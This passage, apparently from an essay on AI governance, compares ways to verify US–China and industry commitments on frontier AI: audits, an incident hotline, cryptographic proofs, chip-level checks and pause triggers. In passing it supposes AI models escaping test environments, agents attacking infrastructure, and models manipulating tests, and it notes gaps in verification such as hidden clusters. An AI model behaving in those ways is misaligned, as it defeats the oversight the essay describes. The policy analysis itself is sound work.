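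Supporters reply that a voluntary accord can start at once, whereas a law may take years. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord also allows for later laws, and Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". But the UN Scientific Advisory Board had warned in 2025 that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

The word "auditor" covers different kinds of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack practices that are normal in older industries, such as extensive use of unpublished company information. It recommends auditing the whole organisation, including internal deployment, information security and how managers make safety decisions. It also proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know what they can and cannot conclude from an audit. An accord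 would be easier to judge if it set a minimum level. Without one, a company could hire an auditor to spend a week reading its policies and count that as the third layer.

The accord does not claim to limit a race between states, so criticising it for not counting chips would be unfair. There would be a mismatch between what it verifies and what it is meant to prevent only if politicians presented it as a substitute for an agreement with China. The executive of the company that sells the most AI chips signed it, but none of its four layers would show where those chips go.

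### The US–China incident channel

A few days before the accord, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The dialogue dates back to a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Asia Society.

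ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to a nuclear hotline and quotes both governments' statements. The American statement refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents", which probably mean the same thing given Trump's use of "SI". But neither statement defines an incident, so the governments might disagree on whether a model that breaks out of a test environment without causing damage counts as one.

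A hotline lets governments talk, but it does not verify anything. It would be most useful in a crisis whose cause is unclear. If AI agents running in an American data centre attacked Chinese power companies, the Chinese government would have to decide within hours whether the attack was an accident or an act of war. An early call from the US government, with the addresses of the machines involved, could help Chinese engineers block the attack and could make retaliation less likely.

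But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call. The recipient needs some way to check the caller's account, and technical records could help. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security research centre, describes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. If the data centre had kept such records and sealed them before the incident, the American government could release the relevant part and China could check that nobody had altered it afterwards. The records would not show whether a person had secretly told the agents to attack, unless they also included the instructions.

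The channel could also shorten the response to a suspected breach of an agreement. At the speeds assumed earlier, 50,000 hidden chips would need about 46 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If it took 20 days to detect the run and another 40 to respond, the response would come about two weeks after the run had finished. Halving the response time would bring the total down to 40 days, about six days before the run finished. This would work only if the officials at the other end had authority to act and both governments had already agreed on what happens if the answer is unsatisfactory.

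The clearest sign that the channel had failed would be a serious incident that one side disclosed late or not at all. A lack of reports is harder to interpret, since there may have been no incidents or the two sides may be afraid to report them. Regular test calls about minor incidents would help distinguish these cases.

### Martin and Kelly's framework

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly move from the game theory of restraint to how to enforce it. They argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

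Those three words describe different levels of assurance. Neither a company's report nor an audit of the jobs it reported would reveal a job the company left out. Another state would need evidence from outside the company's records, such as power readings, to rule out unreported jobs.

A framework that verifies development and deployment is well suited to preventing loss of control and, if it includes checks on customers and safeguards, some kinds of misuse. It is less suited to preventing a race, because both countries could follow every rule while doubling their stocks of chips. Since the case for restraint starts from a race between the two countries, negotiators who adopt this model should also verify how many chips each country has.

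The game-theory article by Martin and Kelly offers a partial answer. If restraint is in each country's own interest, neither has much reason to build a reserve. But each government also has to believe that its rival sees restraint as in its own interest, and audits can support that belief only if the government trusts the rival's auditors.

### Turning goals into checkable claims

No inspector can confirm a goal such as "prevent loss of control". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how such governance goals can become concrete claims that an inspector can test. It draws on past cooperation between the two countries and discusses three ways to verify these claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on 24 November 2026, and its twelve authors come from the United States, China and Britain.

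A checkable claim needs a definite object, a period of time and some possible evidence that would show it to be false. For the three aims, negotiators might write claims like these:

| Goal | Checkable claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse | The model serving customers in March is the one inspectors tested in January | The two hashes differ |
| Prevent loss of control | No job at this site used more than 10^25 FLOP between January and June | Chips did more work than the registered jobs explain |
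| Limit a race | The state controlled no more than 3 million H100-equivalents on 1 July | Inspectors find enough undeclared chips to exceed the limit |

Each claim could be true without its goal being met. Criminals could use an open model instead of the tested one, better methods could produce a dangerous model with fewer than 10^25 FLOP, and a state with 3 million chips could have a secret discovery that makes those chips far more useful. Drafters therefore have to ask again which paths remain open once they have turned a goal into a claim.

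Narrow claims have a large advantage in agreements between rivals because they limit what inspectors need to see. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* recommends that the parties agree on a small set of claims that outsiders can check, while the host withholds its weights, training and customer data, the test questions and details of unrelated equipment. The choice of claims also affects how much equipment the parties must install, because some verification schemes can check only one claim and others can check several.

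**Oversight** relies on people with access, such as auditors, resident inspectors and Amodei's embedded evaluators. They can start work now and can judge, for example, whether a company's explanation of an incident makes sense. This makes oversight the best approach to loss of control inside companies, where the danger may take a form the rules don't cover. It also suits checks on safeguards against misuse. The drawback is that anyone with enough access to make these judgements will also see secrets, and the other side has to trust them.

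**Proof** relies on evidence that an outsider can check by calculation, without trusting whoever supplied it. Dong argues that modern cryptography can already show an outside party that something happened while revealing nothing about the weights or data. As a simple example, matching hashes can show that the model being served is the one that was tested. Proof therefore suits the misuse rule that customers must get the model that inspectors approved. It could also support claims about declared training runs, once detailed proofs need less computing. However, a proof about one machine gives no evidence about machines that nobody declared.

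A proof of secure erasure, which Amodo lists among the supporting technologies, would be useful against hidden copies of a model. A machine uses it to show that it has overwritten its memory. The verifier can send the machine a random file as large as its memory, which leaves no room for old weights, and then ask questions that only a machine holding the whole file could answer quickly. This would let a state show that a particular cluster no longer held a banned model, but it would not affect a copy on a disk elsewhere.

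**Infrastructure** checks are built into chips, networks or data centres. Devices that confirm a chip's location or limit how many chips can work together would help verify limits on racing and large training runs, since both depend on large quantities of hardware. The devices can operate continuously without anyone reading a customer's data. They help little against misuse or with the millions of older chips that lack them. Each side would also want to be sure the other had not built a way around them.

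Most agreements would need to combine the approaches. For example, if an agreement limited training at a declared data centre, devices could record how much work the chips did, hashes could show that nobody had changed the records, and inspectors could visit if the numbers were inconsistent. Amodo would add intelligence and whistleblowers, who may know about a site that appears in no record.

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and industry. They also want the two countries to do verification research that both can trust, since each would be suspicious of a device the other had designed alone, even if it worked perfectly.

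### Preparing verification with China

IFP focuses on building such tools before they are needed. Its report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research.

IFP names three harms that could come from such research. New abilities might help attackers before defenders could prepare, companies might lose control of their models, and power might become concentrated in a company whose internal models were far ahead of everyone else's. All three can arise before a public release, so IFP looks at what happens inside companies. It would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. IFP notes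 that a "paced" industry might still improve its models much faster than today's industry does.

Several of its 23 recommendations concern verification:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy verification technology.
- The consortium would set up hardware for testing it, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.
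- Two American research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would start their own programmes.
- Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other country's cooperation.
- The government would use its new AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI abilities and to prepare verification measures.

The verifiable data centre is probably the most useful of these for an international agreement. Much of the evidence on detection methods so far comes from simulations and single chips. In a working data centre, some engineers could try to hide a training run while others tried to find it, giving negotiators measured detection rates instead of guesses.

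IFP's plan would have difficulty building the mutual trust that Shih and colleagues emphasize. CAISI and American companies would design most of the equipment, and Chinese engineers would look for back doors in it. The results would be more useful if both countries could examine the designs through the dialogue and each could pick chips at random for testing. IFP also wants to extend the American lead with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which it argues would give the United States more time and leverage. But those controls could also make Chinese officials wonder whether verification is another way to find out what they have.

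The plan does not limit anything by itself. IFP argues that preparatory measures should be worthwhile even if automated research proves slow or harmless, whereas a hasty limit could hold back medical and economic progress. That is reasonable as long as governments also decide what would make them impose limits.

Wagman proposes that states negotiate those triggers in advance. The triggers might include a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does alone, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual rise in computing use. If the agreed triggers appeared faster than safeguards improved, certain kinds of development would slow or stop before models reached the dangerous ability.

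The trigger has to allow for the time governments take to react. According to IFP, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. If the parties think the danger begins when AI can do research tasks that take a person four weeks, and they need seven months to confirm a result and enforce a pause, they must set the trigger at two-week tasks. If AI-assisted research halved the doubling time, they would have to set it at one-week tasks. An agreement on loss of control should use the faster rate, because the trigger matters most when progress is speeding up.

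Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that complying makes sense. This standard suits preventing racing better than preventing loss of control.

The next table compares these arrangements. It adds OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss and the training ban that Scher and colleagues propose.

| Proposal | Aim it names | Stage checked | Main gap |
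|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Loss of control and misuse | Training and internal use at companies that take part | Companies and states that admit no evaluators |
| Amodei's global coordination | The same dangers, between states | Not yet specified | No agreed object for rivals to check |
| White House Accord | Misuse and unintended hacking | Training and deployment at companies that signed | Voluntary, and auditors report to the company's board |
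| US–China incident channel | AI incidents | None | Neither side can test the other's account |
| Martin and Kelly's framework | Dangers of a US–China race | Development and deployment | Growing chip stocks, unless the parties count them too |
| Shih and colleagues' three approaches | Shared safety commitments | Depends on the claim | A claim can be true while the danger grows |
| IFP's recommendations | New attack abilities, loss of control and concentrated power | Automated research and computing | Tools for verification, but no limits yet |
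| OpenAI's limits on loss | Loss of control | Pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Scher and colleagues' training ban | Loss of control | Chips, training runs and research | Small hidden clusters and existing models |
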